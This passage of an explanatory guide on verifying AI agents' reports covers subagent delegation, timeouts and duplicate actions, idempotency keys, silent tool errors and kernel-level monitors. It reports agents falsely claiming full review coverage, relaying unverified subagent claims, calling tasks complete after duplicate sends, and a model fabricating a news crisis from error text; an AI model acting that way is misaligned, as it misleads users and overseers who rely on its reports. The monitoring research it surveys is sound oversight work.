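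Some harnesses make the second step impossible. OpenDev, for example, does not save its subagents' messages with the session. It also instructs the main agent to summarise the subagents' results, because the user can't see them. The user therefore reads the main agent's summary of a subagent's summary, with no saved messages to check it against.

Parent agents do not always check their subagents' claims. Smyth and colleagues quote the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A false statement in the final report may therefore come from a subagent's summary, in which case the parent's log would appear to support it.

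In OverclaimBench, the file-review benchmark, ignoring subagents would have produced many false accusations. Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of its 100 runs, Claude Fable 5 in 44, and GLM-5.3 in 74. Smyth and colleagues therefore combined the logs before measuring what each run had read:

1. They collected the subagents' session records, which different harnesses store in different ways.
2. They added the subagents' file-reading calls and the returned text to the parent's transcript.
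3. They counted a file as touched if the parent or any subagent had touched it, and counted it only once if several had.

The combined record shows whether the agents together did the work described in the report, but not what the parent knew, because some of the text reached only a subagent. A parent that repeats a subagent's false claim has given the user a false report, but its own conversation may have contained no evidence against the claim.

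### What happened when agents had to delegate

Smyth and colleagues also did 1,200 new runs to test how delegation affects coverage and honesty. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models each did the five review tasks 20 times under each of two instructions. One instruction told the agent to use subagents for substantial parts of the work and combine their findings, and the other told it to do everything itself. Agents followed these instructions in every run.

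| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of unique lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

Delegation made the reviews better, and average coverage rose for all six models. Claude Opus 5 reported 95.7% of the planted defects with subagents, compared with 69.7% without them. The reports also contained fewer false claims of full coverage, but mainly because more reviews were complete. Each column below accounts for 600 runs, with counts calculated from the published percentages:

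| Outcome | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Admitted the gap | 66 | 12 |
| Did not disclose the gap | 69 | 85 |
| Claimed full coverage | 207 | 98 |

When agents delegated, the share of all runs with misleading reports, which hid a gap or falsely claimed full coverage, fell from 46% to about 31%. But among runs that left the review incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This increase was clear among the Claude models. Among the GPT models, the share was already close to 100%, and delegation did not significantly change it.

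This increase doesn't prove that delegation makes agents less honest, because the 195 reviews that remained incomplete with subagents may differ from the 342 that were incomplete without them. If delegation mostly completed the reviews in which an agent would otherwise have admitted a gap, a smaller share of the remaining reports would admit one, even if no agent had changed how it reported. The experiment does show that better coverage did not make reports on the remaining incomplete reviews more reliable.

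When the Claude models worked alone, every incomplete review either admitted the gap or falsely claimed full coverage. With subagents, 18 of their 85 incomplete reviews did neither. One possible reason is that a parent cannot disclose a gap it doesn't know about. A parent could ask each subagent for a list of the files it had opened, then compare those lists with the folder, but the lists would also need checking against the subagents' logs. Smyth and colleagues did not test instructing parents to do this.

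## Timeouts, retries and repeated effects

Entry 4 of the billing log is a `send_email` call that timed out, which means that the harness stopped waiting before a reply arrived. Four different situations would produce the same entry:

| What happened | Emails from this call |
|---|---|
| The request never reached the mail service | 0 |
| The request arrived, but the service failed to send the email | 0 |
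| The service sent the email, but its reply never arrived | 1 |
| The service was still working on the request | 0 so far, perhaps 1 later |

Trofimov and Novikov point out in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) that the outcome is unknown only to the harness. The email was either sent or not.

An agent that acts before it knows whether a call succeeded can go wrong in three ways. Suppose its invoice payment times out. If it pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get back money it never paid.

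### Delivery guarantees and idempotent operations

Engineers distinguish three guarantees for requests that may go unanswered:

- At-most-once: the client never repeats a request. The action can't happen twice, but it may not happen at all.
- At-least-once: the client repeats the request until it receives a confirmation. Once it has one, the action has happened, possibly several times.
- Effectively-once: the client repeats the request as often as necessary, and the service ignores the repeats. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, use the more common name "exactly-once".

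Repeating an operation does no harm if it is idempotent, meaning that doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Closing a ticket is idempotent, but adding a comment twice leaves two comments. HTTP, the protocol behind most web services, classifies its request types this way. IANA's *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014) lists GET, which reads something, and DELETE as idempotent, but not POST, which services often use to create a payment or an order. According to ApyHub's *What Is an Idempotent Request?*, clients following the HTTP standard, RFC 9110, should not automatically retry a non-idempotent request unless they know that a repeat is safe or that the original never took effect.

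The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used interface between agents and outside tools, similarly lets a server label a tool as idempotent. Trofimov and Novikov examined the labels on 98,291 MCP tools and note that nothing enforces them. A checker therefore can't treat the label as proof that a repeated call was harmless.

### Idempotency keys

Payment services make POST requests safe to repeat with an idempotency key, a unique string that the client creates for one action and sends with every attempt at it. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes the rules for version 1 of the payment company's interface:

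1. The client sends a request with a new key.
2. Once the work has begun, Stripe saves the response under that key.
3. If the client sends the same key again, Stripe returns the saved response without doing the work again.
4. If the repeated request has different parameters, Stripe returns an error.

Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* says that if a customer's payment succeeds but the reply is lost, the client can send the request again with the same idempotency key and the customer will pay only once. Adyen, another payment company, also advises clients to retry with the same key after a timeout.

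Two successful log entries with the same key therefore normally represent one payment. But Stripe also saves failures, so a second server error under the same key may be a copy of the first response and doesn't show that the payment failed twice. Stripe may also delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old and treats a later request with a deleted key as new, so two entries with the same key on different days could be two payments.

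Some errors show that an attempt had no effect. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* lists errors that occur before the work begins, such as invalid parameters or too many requests.

An agent's retry may differ from its original request. tianpan.co's *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026) points out that an ordinary program resends the same request, whereas an agent reads the error and writes a new call, which may reword an argument or add a field. If the harness creates the idempotency key by hashing the request, the changed call gets a different key and the service treats it as a new action.

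### Retries that leave no entry

The agent, the harness and the client library (the code a tool uses to communicate with a service) can each repeat a request. In *Retrying HTTP Requests*, Nottingham (2016) distinguishes retries that a user starts from automatic retries by the HTTP client, and concludes that no web application can count on a request not being retried, even if the request isn't idempotent. Some servers prompt retries when they are unavailable by sending a `Retry-After` header, which gives the expected length of the outage (Fielding, 2022, *HTTP Semantics*).

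If the log records only the model's calls and their final results, several requests can appear as one entry. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) measured the effect of such hidden retries in LIMBO, a set of six simulated services that includes billing, email and software deployment. LIMBO makes a chosen request fail in a chosen way and keeps its own list of every effect. In one condition, a layer between the model and the services silently retried timeouts and server errors up to three times. Across four models, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Whenever a reply was lost, the layer repeated the action before the model could see that anything had gone wrong.

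Better retry code can leave the same gap in the log. Mansoor and colleagues' wrapper checks whether an action took effect before repeating it, but it doesn't report to the model any uncertain results it has resolved.

A network can also deliver one request twice. The service then performs the action twice and returns a normal success, so the log has one entry and no error for the agent or the checker to notice. Logging every outgoing request would reveal retries by a client library, but not duplicates created later in the network.

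### What agents do after a timeout

Three studies from 2026 measured repeated effects by injecting faults into simulated services. Li's is the largest, with 25,930 runs, nine models and three production harnesses. Most runs contained one fault, and almost all of the tasks told the agent to perform every action exactly once. In the main comparison, the shares of runs with a duplicate were:

| Fault | What the agent saw | Six stronger models | Two weaker models |
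|---|---|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% | 18% |
| The action succeeded, but the service returned an error | Server error | 8% | 47% |
| The request was still in progress | Timeout | 56% | About 70% |
| The network delivered the request twice | Success | 74% | 75% |

These rates follow a deliberate fault, so they don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary work. The stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely repeated an action when only the reply was missing, because they looked for its effect before trying again. The instruction to act exactly once also helped. When Li removed it for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve.

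Checking doesn't help while the original request is still in progress. Li proves that an agent can't avoid duplicates by checking alone unless it knows how long a request can take. The proof compares two situations:

1. The original request never arrived. To complete the task, the agent must eventually send it again.
2. The original request is delayed and will take effect after that moment. Until then, every check returns the same result as in the first situation, so the agent sends the request again here too. Both requests take effect.

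In 123 runs, agents waited at least a minute before retrying, and all 123 produced a duplicate. Most had waited as long as the documentation says new items take to appear in a search, but they counted from the error rather than from when the original request would finish, which was unknown.

A log that shows a timeout, a search that finds nothing and a successful second attempt therefore doesn't establish that the action happened only once. A longer wait helps only if it outlasts the delay. When Li varied the delay between 40 seconds and two hours, a harness that allowed an hour before checking got exactly-once results in 84% of runs, and runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes. When every write supported idempotency keys and the harness attached them, 94% of runs got exactly-once results, and the average fell to 1.5 minutes.

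When every write accepted a key, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with faults. Among retries of delayed requests, none of the 432 that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Duplicates came from 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had no key, and from two retries for which the agent had invented a new key, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one.

The agents' reports rarely revealed the duplicates. Of the 1,279 runs in the main comparison that produced a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed in 90%, and in 80% it also listed no uncertain operations. The published rates suggest that in nearly half of these runs, the network had delivered a request twice and the agent had seen only a success, so it had no warning to report. In the others, the log normally contains a timeout or an error that the agent could have mentioned.

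Mansoor and colleagues' experiment is much smaller. They ran one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, 300 times on two tasks, with three levels of faults. Without the wrapper, 20% to 76% of runs contained a duplicate, depending on the task and fault level, compared with 0% to 20% with it. The prompt for the runs without the wrapper told the agent to retry without checking, so their results don't measure how the model would have behaved by default.

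Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, replayed 96 recorded responses through different versions of a harness instead of using live models. After crashes and repeated deliveries, simple versions repeated an effect in 117 of 200 trials, and the full version did so in none. Xu then turned off the full version's check of the service after a crash. The idempotency key still prevented duplicates, but in all 100 trials where a crash followed the action, the harness could not tell whether the action had happened.

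### Grouping attempts into actions

Retries break the match between claims and log entries in both directions. Several entries may represent one effect, and one claim may have several effects behind it. The following rules deal with most cases:

1. Group calls by operation and by the arguments that identify the action. For an email these might be the recipient and subject, and for a payment the customer, amount and invoice number. Requiring every argument to match would miss a reworded retry. Check the user's request too, because two similar calls may be two actions that the user wanted.
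2. Label each attempt in the group as effective, ineffective or undecided. A write that timed out or returned a general server error is undecided. A request that the service rejected before starting work is ineffective.
3. Look for later entries that settle an undecided attempt. If a search finds the new item, the attempt probably worked. A search that finds nothing settles the matter only if the request can no longer be in progress and the search is up to date.
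4. Count effects, not attempts.
5. Keep failed and undecided attempts in the verdict, even if the last attempt succeeded.

Under rule 3, an error can be evidence that an action succeeded. One of Xu's operations could change a case's state only from a specified earlier state. After a lost reply, the simple harnesses resent the request, and the service rejected it because the first request had already changed the state. The log would contain a timeout and a rejection, although the action had succeeded once. A checker still has to consider whether someone else made the change.

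Rule 4 gives a range when the log doesn't give an exact number. Let `s` be the number of successful attempts in a group, `u` the number of undecided ones and `n` the number of effects. If no attempts share a key, the successes are genuine and each entry represents one request that took effect at most once, then:

`s ≤ n ≤ s + u`

If a client library may have repeated each request up to `r` times without logging it, the upper limit is higher:

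`s ≤ n ≤ (s + u)(r + 1)`

If all the attempts carried the same key, the service honours keys and the key had not expired, `n` can't be more than 1.

### How many emails the agent sent

Entries 4 and 5 form one group if both calls had the same recipient and subject. Entry 4 timed out, so it is undecided. Entry 5 returned "queued", which shows that the service accepted the email but not that it was delivered. With `s = 1` and `u = 1`, the service accepted one or two emails. If the email tool silently retries each call up to three times, as in Li's test, the maximum is eight.

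In one of Li's runs, GPT-5.4 mini left a similar log. Its first `mail_send` call returned a server error and its second succeeded, but the service had sent both emails. The agent reported the task as completed.

The verdict on "once" depends on what else the checker can find:

| Additional evidence | Emails accepted | Verdict on "once" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 or 2, or more with hidden retries | Log cannot decide |
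| The calls had different keys | 1 or 2, or more if the service ignores keys | Log cannot decide |
| The calls had the same key, and the service honours keys | 1 | Supported |
| The mail service's own record lists one email | 1 | Supported |
| The mail service's own record lists two emails | 2 | Contradicted |

A key in the arguments isn't enough by itself, because some services accept the field and ignore it. Only one of the four social platforms in LIMBO honours the key. Checking the mail service's record too early can also miss a message, because LIMBO's Sent folder can take two minutes to show a new one, and the request in entry 4 might still have been in progress when the agent wrote its report.

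The agent could have avoided the problem by writing that its first attempt to email finance timed out, that the mail service accepted the second, and that finance might receive the message twice, all of which the two log entries support.

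## Tool errors that look like success

A silent tool error is a failure that reaches the agent as a normal result, so unlike a timeout, it gives the agent no sign that something may have gone wrong. A shell pipe that hides a failing exit status can cause one, but so can tools that don't involve a shell.

The table shows six forms of tool error that look like success. The first log line comes from a public tool's recorded response, reported in *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026). The other five log lines are invented.

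| Form | Log line | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Error message inside a successful response | `airportflights`: `{"Error": "invalid ident, ..."}`, status: success | The service rejected the airport code |
| Empty result that stands for a refused query | `list_backups`: `[]`, error flag false | The operating system denied access to the folder |
| Stale or cached data | `get_stock`: `{"in_stock": 14}`, error flag false | The number was a day old, and the item had sold out |
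| Partial write | `export_invoices`: "export complete", error flag false | The disk filled up after 212 of 400 invoices |
| Request accepted but not carried out | `send_email`: "queued", error flag false | The mail service later rejected the address |
| Attempts reported as successes | `submit_pages`: "38 pages submitted", error flag false | The search engine rejected all 38 |

Only the first line contains a sign of the failure, which a checker could find by searching the output for error messages. The other five lines could also have come from calls that worked.

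*The model will tell you it worked when it didn't* (Leth, 2026) describes a real case of the last form. A feature on Leth's website notified search engines when pages changed, then reported how many pages it had submitted. It was counting attempts, and the service had rejected all of them. Leth's cache-clearing tool had a similar fault that week. It returned a success message even for names that didn't match any page.

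Empty results can also mislead people investigating a failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a backup to an external drive that failed for 60 days because macOS denied access to scheduled jobs. The same restriction blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned empty output that the system recorded as normal. Wu's tools now save error messages separately and label refused queries, so a refusal no longer looks like an empty folder.

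### Who sets the error flag

A result from a remote service passes through several programs before it reaches the log, and each has its own way of signalling failure. Suppose the harness in the billing example reaches its email tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP):

| Where the failure occurs | Signal | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| Mail service | An HTTP status code that starts with 4 or 5 | The mail service |
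| Exchange between harness and tool server | An error object instead of a result | The tool server |
| Email tool | `isError: true` in the result | The tool's own code |

In the HTTP standard, status codes that start with 2 mean that the server received, understood and accepted the request. Codes that start with 4 indicate a problem with the request, and those that start with 5 indicate a problem with the server. Codes that start with 2 don't always mean that the work is complete. For example, 206 means that the response contains only part of the requested data. A badly written service can also return 200, the usual success code, with an error message in the response body.

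Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors, such as a request for an unknown tool, from tool execution errors, such as a departure date in the past. A tool execution error arrives inside an otherwise successful reply, with `isError` set to true. A log that records only whether a reply arrived would list the failed call as a success.

The two kinds of error also differ in whether the model sees them. The specification recommends passing tool execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request, but makes passing on protocol errors optional. Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* gives this as the reason for reclassifying invalid inputs as tool execution errors. The log may therefore contain errors that the agent did not see.

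If a tool doesn't set the `isError` flag, it defaults to false, which means success, according to the Model Context Protocol reference for Kotlin. Suppose the mail service rejects a request with code 429 (too many requests), and the email tool copies the reply into its result without setting the flag. The harness would then log a normal result. In Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, the flag is also absent when a call fails because of a protocol or client error, so a checker can't treat a missing flag as evidence of success.

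An MCP tool can also publish a schema, which lists the fields its results should contain and their types. Comparing each result with the schema would catch a missing price or a word in place of a number, but not an outdated price.

Studies of MCP software have found faults at several of these points. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes errors that servers fail to return as error objects, and results that are lost after a tool finishes and before they reach the agent. In the second case, the action may still have succeeded. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) identifies 18 issues in how tool responses are handled, three of them involving poor error reporting. Counts of known issues are a poor guide to how often silent errors occur, because errors that go unnoticed aren't reported.

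### What "queued" means in the billing log

The result of entry 5, "queued", resembles HTTP's status code 202, "Accepted", which means that the server has accepted a request but hasn't finished processing it. The standard calls the response "intentionally noncommittal", because the server may never carry out the request. HTTP has no way to send a second status code later, so the server should give the request's current status and tell the client where to check for updates.

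"Queued" is therefore not an error. Assuming the word came from the mail service, it accurately describes what had happened when the tool returned. If the service later rejected the address or failed to deliver the message, entry 5 would not change.

| Claim | Verdict from entry 5 |
|---|---|
| The agent submitted an email to finance | Supported |
| The mail service delivered the email | Log cannot decide |

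"I emailed finance" could mean that the agent sent the email or that finance received it. A checker could reasonably accept the claim in the first sense, since people often say they have emailed someone as soon as they press send. But this user asked the agent to let finance know, which requires the message to arrive. The most useful verdict is that the service accepted an email and that delivery is unconfirmed. The timeout in entry 4 also leaves the number of emails uncertain.

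To confirm delivery, the agent could have asked the mail service for the message's status a few minutes later, or looked for a notice that delivery had failed. Entry 5 is the last in the log, so the agent did neither.

### Silent failures in a production system

Wu studied 22 incidents that occurred between April and June 2026 in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. In each one, something was failing while every automated indicator looked normal. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

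| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A text tool on macOS stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A program looked for a file in three places, none of which was its location in production |
| Errors lost or stripped of their cause | 5 | For months, 67 automated checks ran no code and passed |
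| Fabrication | 4 | A model turned cached error messages into a news analysis |
| Skipped steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | A restart script reported success without checking the service |

Some of the examples are smaller events within a larger incident.

People reading the system's output caught about 70% of the silent failures, although the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. The failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In one case, a program had logged the problem, but nobody read the entry. A checker that read every entry might have found that failure sooner.

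The 70% figure doesn't show that people are generally better than tests at finding failures. Wu included only failures that had got past the tests, and notes that the system's operator may have been unusually attentive. Failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study aren't counted. Wu also classified the incidents with help from Claude, which had helped build the system, and no independent reviewer checked the classifications. Many of the incidents involved scheduling or monitoring, so the percentages don't apply directly to agents' tool calls.

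### Whether the tool or the agent is at fault

The fabricated news analysis began with a partial write:

1. An invalid character in some text stopped a program while it was writing a request.
2. The server rejected the incomplete request with code 400.
3. A logging mistake put the error message into the cache where the job stored its findings.
4. A model, asked to find themes in those findings, wrote about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this to the user as a routine digest.

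Wu blames the system for giving the model bad input and thinks the model behaved as trained. But the cached text included the words "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON", so the model had evidence of a failure and could have mentioned it. The logging mistake explains how the errors reached the model, but not why it reported a crisis that never happened.

An agent can give the user the same false report whether it ignored an error in a tool result or accurately repeated a faulty tool's result. A log can prove that the agent ignored an error, because it contains both the error and the later claim of success. But if the tool returned a false result, the log alone doesn't reveal the problem, because a working tool could have produced an identical entry.

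| What the agent received | What it reported | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| A result flagged as an error | Success, with no later successful attempt | The agent ignored an error |
| An error message without a flag | Success | The agent ignored an error, and the tool failed to flag it |
| An implausible value, such as a negative price | The value, as fact | The agent missed a warning sign |
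| A normal-looking result | The same result | The report matches the result, which may be false |

Before concluding that an agent ignored an error, a checker should confirm that the error reached the model. The harness may have withheld a protocol error, or removed an old result from the conversation before the agent wrote its report.

A checker should also judge whether a claim is true separately from whether the agent was honest. If the tool returned "sent" but the mail service's records show that the email never went out, the claim "I sent the email" is false, even though the agent had good reason to make it. The user needs to know that the email didn't go out, and someone assessing the agent's honesty needs to know what the tool returned.

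### How agents respond to faulty results

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, built a benchmark called ToolMaze to test whether agents notice and recover from tool failures. It has 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools, for jobs such as booking flights and looking up share prices. Each task runs once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, which combine two distinctions:

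- An explicit fault returns an error such as code 503, while an implicit fault returns a result in a valid format with missing, contradictory or impossible content.
- A transient fault affects only the first call, while a permanent fault affects every call to that tool.

An agent recovers by repeating the call, finding another route, or stopping if there is none. When the prompt warned of possible failures, the nine models recovered at these average rates. The implicit rates are the explicit rates minus the published gaps.

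| | Explicit fault | Implicit fault |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

A transient fault disappears if the agent repeats the call, so the gap in the first row mostly reflects whether agents noticed the fault. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when the tools worked, but only about 6% with either kind of implicit fault. The warning raised the completion rates for the two kinds of fault to 28% and 25%. Newer models may do better.

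Both versions of the prompt included a rule that agents must never report a step as completed unless they had called the tool and received its result. An agent can follow this rule and still mislead the user, because an error that looks like success is still a result. ToolMaze doesn't measure how often this happens, since it scores whether agents complete the task and recover, not whether their reports are true.

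### Checking results against rules from clean runs

Panthi and Abdelfattah's Outcome Monitors look for implicit faults in individual tool results. The method has three steps:

1. Before the agent starts, a program examines clean runs, in which the tools worked normally, and finds rules that each tool's results always followed.
2. Each time a tool returns a result, the program checks it against that tool's rules. If the result breaks none of them, it goes to the agent unchanged.
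3. If the result breaks a rule, the program adds a notice that identifies the rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover. The agent still sees the original result and can ignore the notice.

For ToolMaze, the program found 15,041 rules in 400 clean runs, in under two seconds and without using a language model. The rules it applied to a task never came from runs of that task. They include:

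| Rule | Evidence needed to adopt it | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| A field must be present | It appears in every clean result | A price has no currency |
| A number must be positive | At least three samples, all above zero | A share price is negative |
| A value must belong to a known category | At least four samples with no more than eight different values | An unknown currency code |
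| Two numbers must fit a fixed linear relation | At least four samples, with at least three different values, that fit the same formula | A cart's subtotal doesn't fit its number of items |
| A field must repeat the agent's request | At least two matching pairs and no mismatches | The agent asks about one flight and gets another |

The linear relation has the form

`g = αf + β`

where `f` and `g` are two fields in the same result and the program estimates `α` and `β` from the clean runs. In a separate test with a simulated shop, Panthi and Abdelfattah took rules from the shop's order database instead. One required the net payment for an order to equal the total price of its items, unless the customer had cancelled it.

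On the harder ToolMaze tasks, the monitor flagged 79.6% of implicit faults and raised false alarms on 1.39% of normal results. An earlier version that checked only the format of results caught 55% of the faults and raised false alarms on 18% of normal results. Because a run contains many results, even a low false-alarm rate per result can affect a larger share of runs. In a separate test without faults, the monitor gave at least one false notice in 14 of 114 runs.

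Panthi and Abdelfattah then gave four models 80 of the harder tasks, each with an implicit fault. The models completed 10.9% of the tasks without the monitor and 28.1% with it (90 of 320 runs). After a notice, they switched to one of the suggested substitutes 49% of the time.

The list of tools seems to have produced the gain. In a control experiment, two models did 57 other tasks in three conditions, with the same general warning attached to every tool result in two of them:

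| What the agent received | Tasks completed, out of 114 |
|---|---|
| No warning | 29 |
| Warning alone | 30 |
| Warning and list of alternative tools | 43 |

In another test, notices that identified the broken rule did no better than a general warning with the same list of tools (40 tasks completed, compared with 43). The experiments were too small to detect differences below about 18 percentage points, so identifying the rule may still help somewhat. The lists came from ToolMaze's data on which tools can replace each other, and developers of other systems may have to compile their own.

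The notice also helps someone checking the agent's report, provided the harness keeps it in the log. If the agent presents the suspicious value as fact without mentioning the warning, the checker can prove that the agent had reason to doubt it. This doesn't prove that the value was wrong, because the notice may be a false alarm.

All of these completion results come from faults that Panthi and Abdelfattah injected by changing only the text that the model saw. The simulated services kept working correctly, so the experiments don't show how well agents recover from naturally occurring failures. The faults may also have suited the detector, since both centered on values that contradict each other or make no sense.

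To test this, the researchers created eight types of fault from Wu's taxonomy. The author of the faults had not seen the monitor's rules. Detection fell to about 46%, and the monitor did not change the number of tasks completed. The results for three of the types, combined across two models, were:

| Fault | Detected |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date information | 14 of 20 |
| An error page in place of data | 6 of 20 |
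| Data cut off partway | 0 of 16 |

With one of the models, the monitor caught 25 of 30 faults that changed a structured value, such as a number or category, but only 6 of 27 that changed the content of plausible text. Many tool results, including emails, web pages and command output, consist mostly of such text.

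## Records kept outside the agent's own harness

A tool that wrongly reports success can leave the same log entry as a tool that works. To tell them apart, a checker needs a record that neither the agent nor its harness wrote. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that none keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework.

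A harness that isn't designed to mislead can still leave gaps in its log. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and asks for a single call, but it saves neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, 19 of 28 SWE-agent records in a test with GPT-5.5 lacked calls that the model had made. The harness had rejected those calls, so no completed action was missing, but the records didn't show that any calls had been left out.

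Three outside records can supply some of what the harness's log lacks:

| Record | Stages of an action it covers | What ties an event to a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| The operating system's record of programs | Started; finished, if it keeps exit statuses | Process ancestry, time and arguments |
| A file-system monitor | Took effect, for files | Time and file path |
| The remote service's own log | Took effect, for that service | Account, time, and an identifier or the arguments |

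None of them shows the model requesting an action or the harness sending it, so a checker still needs the harness's log.

### Programs and files

Linux has two common ways to record which programs start. The older is auditd, a program that collects reports of chosen events from the kernel, the core of the operating system. The newer is eBPF, which lets an administrator load small programs into the kernel that run whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or opening a file. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent-Warden* that audit-based systems lose time switching between programs and copying data out of the kernel, but they give no figure for auditd.

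Such a record could recover information that the shell commands kept out of the billing log. In `pytest tests/billing | tail -5`, the shell starts `pytest` and `tail` as separate processes, so a record that keeps exit statuses would include the one from `pytest`. It would also include the exit status of `migrate.py` and show whether `serve.sh` started, but it would not show whether the migration left the database in the right state.

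Cui and colleagues' monitor, Agent-Warden, records a file operation only after the kernel reports that it succeeded. A successful write doesn't prove that the file's contents changed. On Linux, the `sed -i` command in the earlier timeout example writes a new copy of the file even when it changes nothing. Agent-Warden also misses some writes, including those made through memory-mapped files, so a file can change without a recorded write.

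Some monitors take a snapshot of the running processes at regular intervals instead. This works on more operating systems but misses programs that start and finish between snapshots. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, tested this with programs that ran for about 16 milliseconds. Their collector detected 18 of 30 when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none of 30 when it checked every half second. Many shell commands finish this quickly, so a process missing from the snapshots doesn't show that the agent never ran the command.

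A file-system monitor records when programs create, change, move or delete files. It can record a file that a program created and deleted during a tool call, which comparing the folder before and after the call would miss. The notifications in Wong and Chen's collector don't identify the process that made a change. A checker can look for the tool call that was running at the time, but a background process or another agent may have made the change.

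### Tying an event to a tool call

Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, describe an eBPF monitor that combines three clues:

1. Process ancestry. The kernel records which process started which. In the billing example, the harness starts a shell and the shell starts `pytest`, so a checker can trace `pytest` back to the harness.
2. Time. The monitor looks for actions that begin soon after a reply from the model, using a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
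3. Arguments. It looks for file names, web addresses and commands from the model's reply in the arguments of the later system calls.

A program's ancestry alone isn't enough to identify the tool call that started it, because programs from every call may descend from the same harness. The program's timing and arguments narrow the choice. AgentSight also reads the traffic between the agent and the model where the computer encrypts and decrypts it, so it has its own record of what the model requested.

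The clues can still fit more than one process, for example when two subagents run the same test command at once. Wong and Chen's program links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one that fits, within at most three seconds by default. In their tests, a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. The cautious version can also make a false link if the monitor missed the right process and recorded a similar one, because the similar process is then the only candidate. Wong and Chen therefore mark every link based on these clues as an inference.

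Ancestry and time both fail when an agent schedules work for later. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, give the example of an agent that installs a malicious script to run every hour. The system's scheduler starts the script long after the agent has exited, so the new process doesn't descend from the agent and falls outside any short time window. Their monitor attaches a label to the exchange with the model and passes it to the processes and files that follow from it:

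1. The agent's process carries the label.
2. When the process writes the script, the script's file receives the label.
3. When the scheduler opens or runs the file, the scheduler's process receives it too.

In a test of this case, the label linked the script's later network connection to the exchange that had produced the script. Agent-Warden passes a marker through files in a similar way, but loses it if the computer restarts or the kernel drops its data about the file from memory. Labels can also spread too far, because a process that opens a labelled file may then do unrelated work. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often their labels are wrong.

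The published costs vary widely:

| Monitor | Measured by | Workload | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSight | Zheng and colleagues | Claude Code on three programming tasks | 0.4% to 4.9% |
| AgentSight | Bao and colleagues | Claude Code on three similar tasks | 1.7% to 4.5% |
| AgentLoupe | Bao and colleagues | The same tasks as in the row above | 4.5% to 8.0% |
| Agent-Warden | Cui and colleagues | 1,000 artificial cycles of starting programs and changing files | 0.2% to 3.5% |
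| ExecWeave, with snapshots and a file monitor | Wong and Chen | Three artificial workloads with many files and processes | 62% to 409% |

The eBPF monitors appear to add little enough overhead for everyday use, although the exact percentages are uncertain. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with the monitor and three times without, and Bao and colleagues ran each five times per setup. AgentLoupe's compilation task finished slightly faster with the monitor on and label tracking off than with no monitor, so ordinary variation may explain part of these differences. ExecWeave's figures include starting and stopping the collector, which affects short jobs most. Its shortest workload rose from 0.09 to 0.47 seconds, and its longest from 4.1 to 6.7 seconds.

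### The end-to-end argument and remote logs

A local monitor can show that an agent's computer contacted a mail service, but not what the service did next, so the service's own record matters. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) make a similar argument about network design in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, using the example of copying a file from one computer to another. A disk may misread the file, a program may corrupt it in memory, or the network may lose part of it. Checks on individual steps can't rule out an error between them, so the receiving computer has to read the finished file back from its disk and compare it with the original, for example by using a checksum.

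Saltzer, Reed and Clark give a real example from a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between gateways. One gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data inside its own memory, where no network check applied. The swaps corrupted an operating system's source files, and the owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand. The paper concludes that checks along the way can improve performance, because catching an error early avoids repeating the whole transfer, but they can't replace the check at the end.

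An agent's exit statuses and tool results are also intermediate checks. For the final check of the billing agent's work, a checker should look at the database, the running service and finance's mailbox. If the checker can't see the mailbox, the mail service's log is the next best evidence.

A remote log adds no work to the agent's computer. Its cost is mainly in access, since another team or company may hold it, and in keeping it long enough to be useful. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* works through an invented case in which a firm checks whether a person approved every outgoing email with an attachment. For one email, three records agree:

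| Time | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
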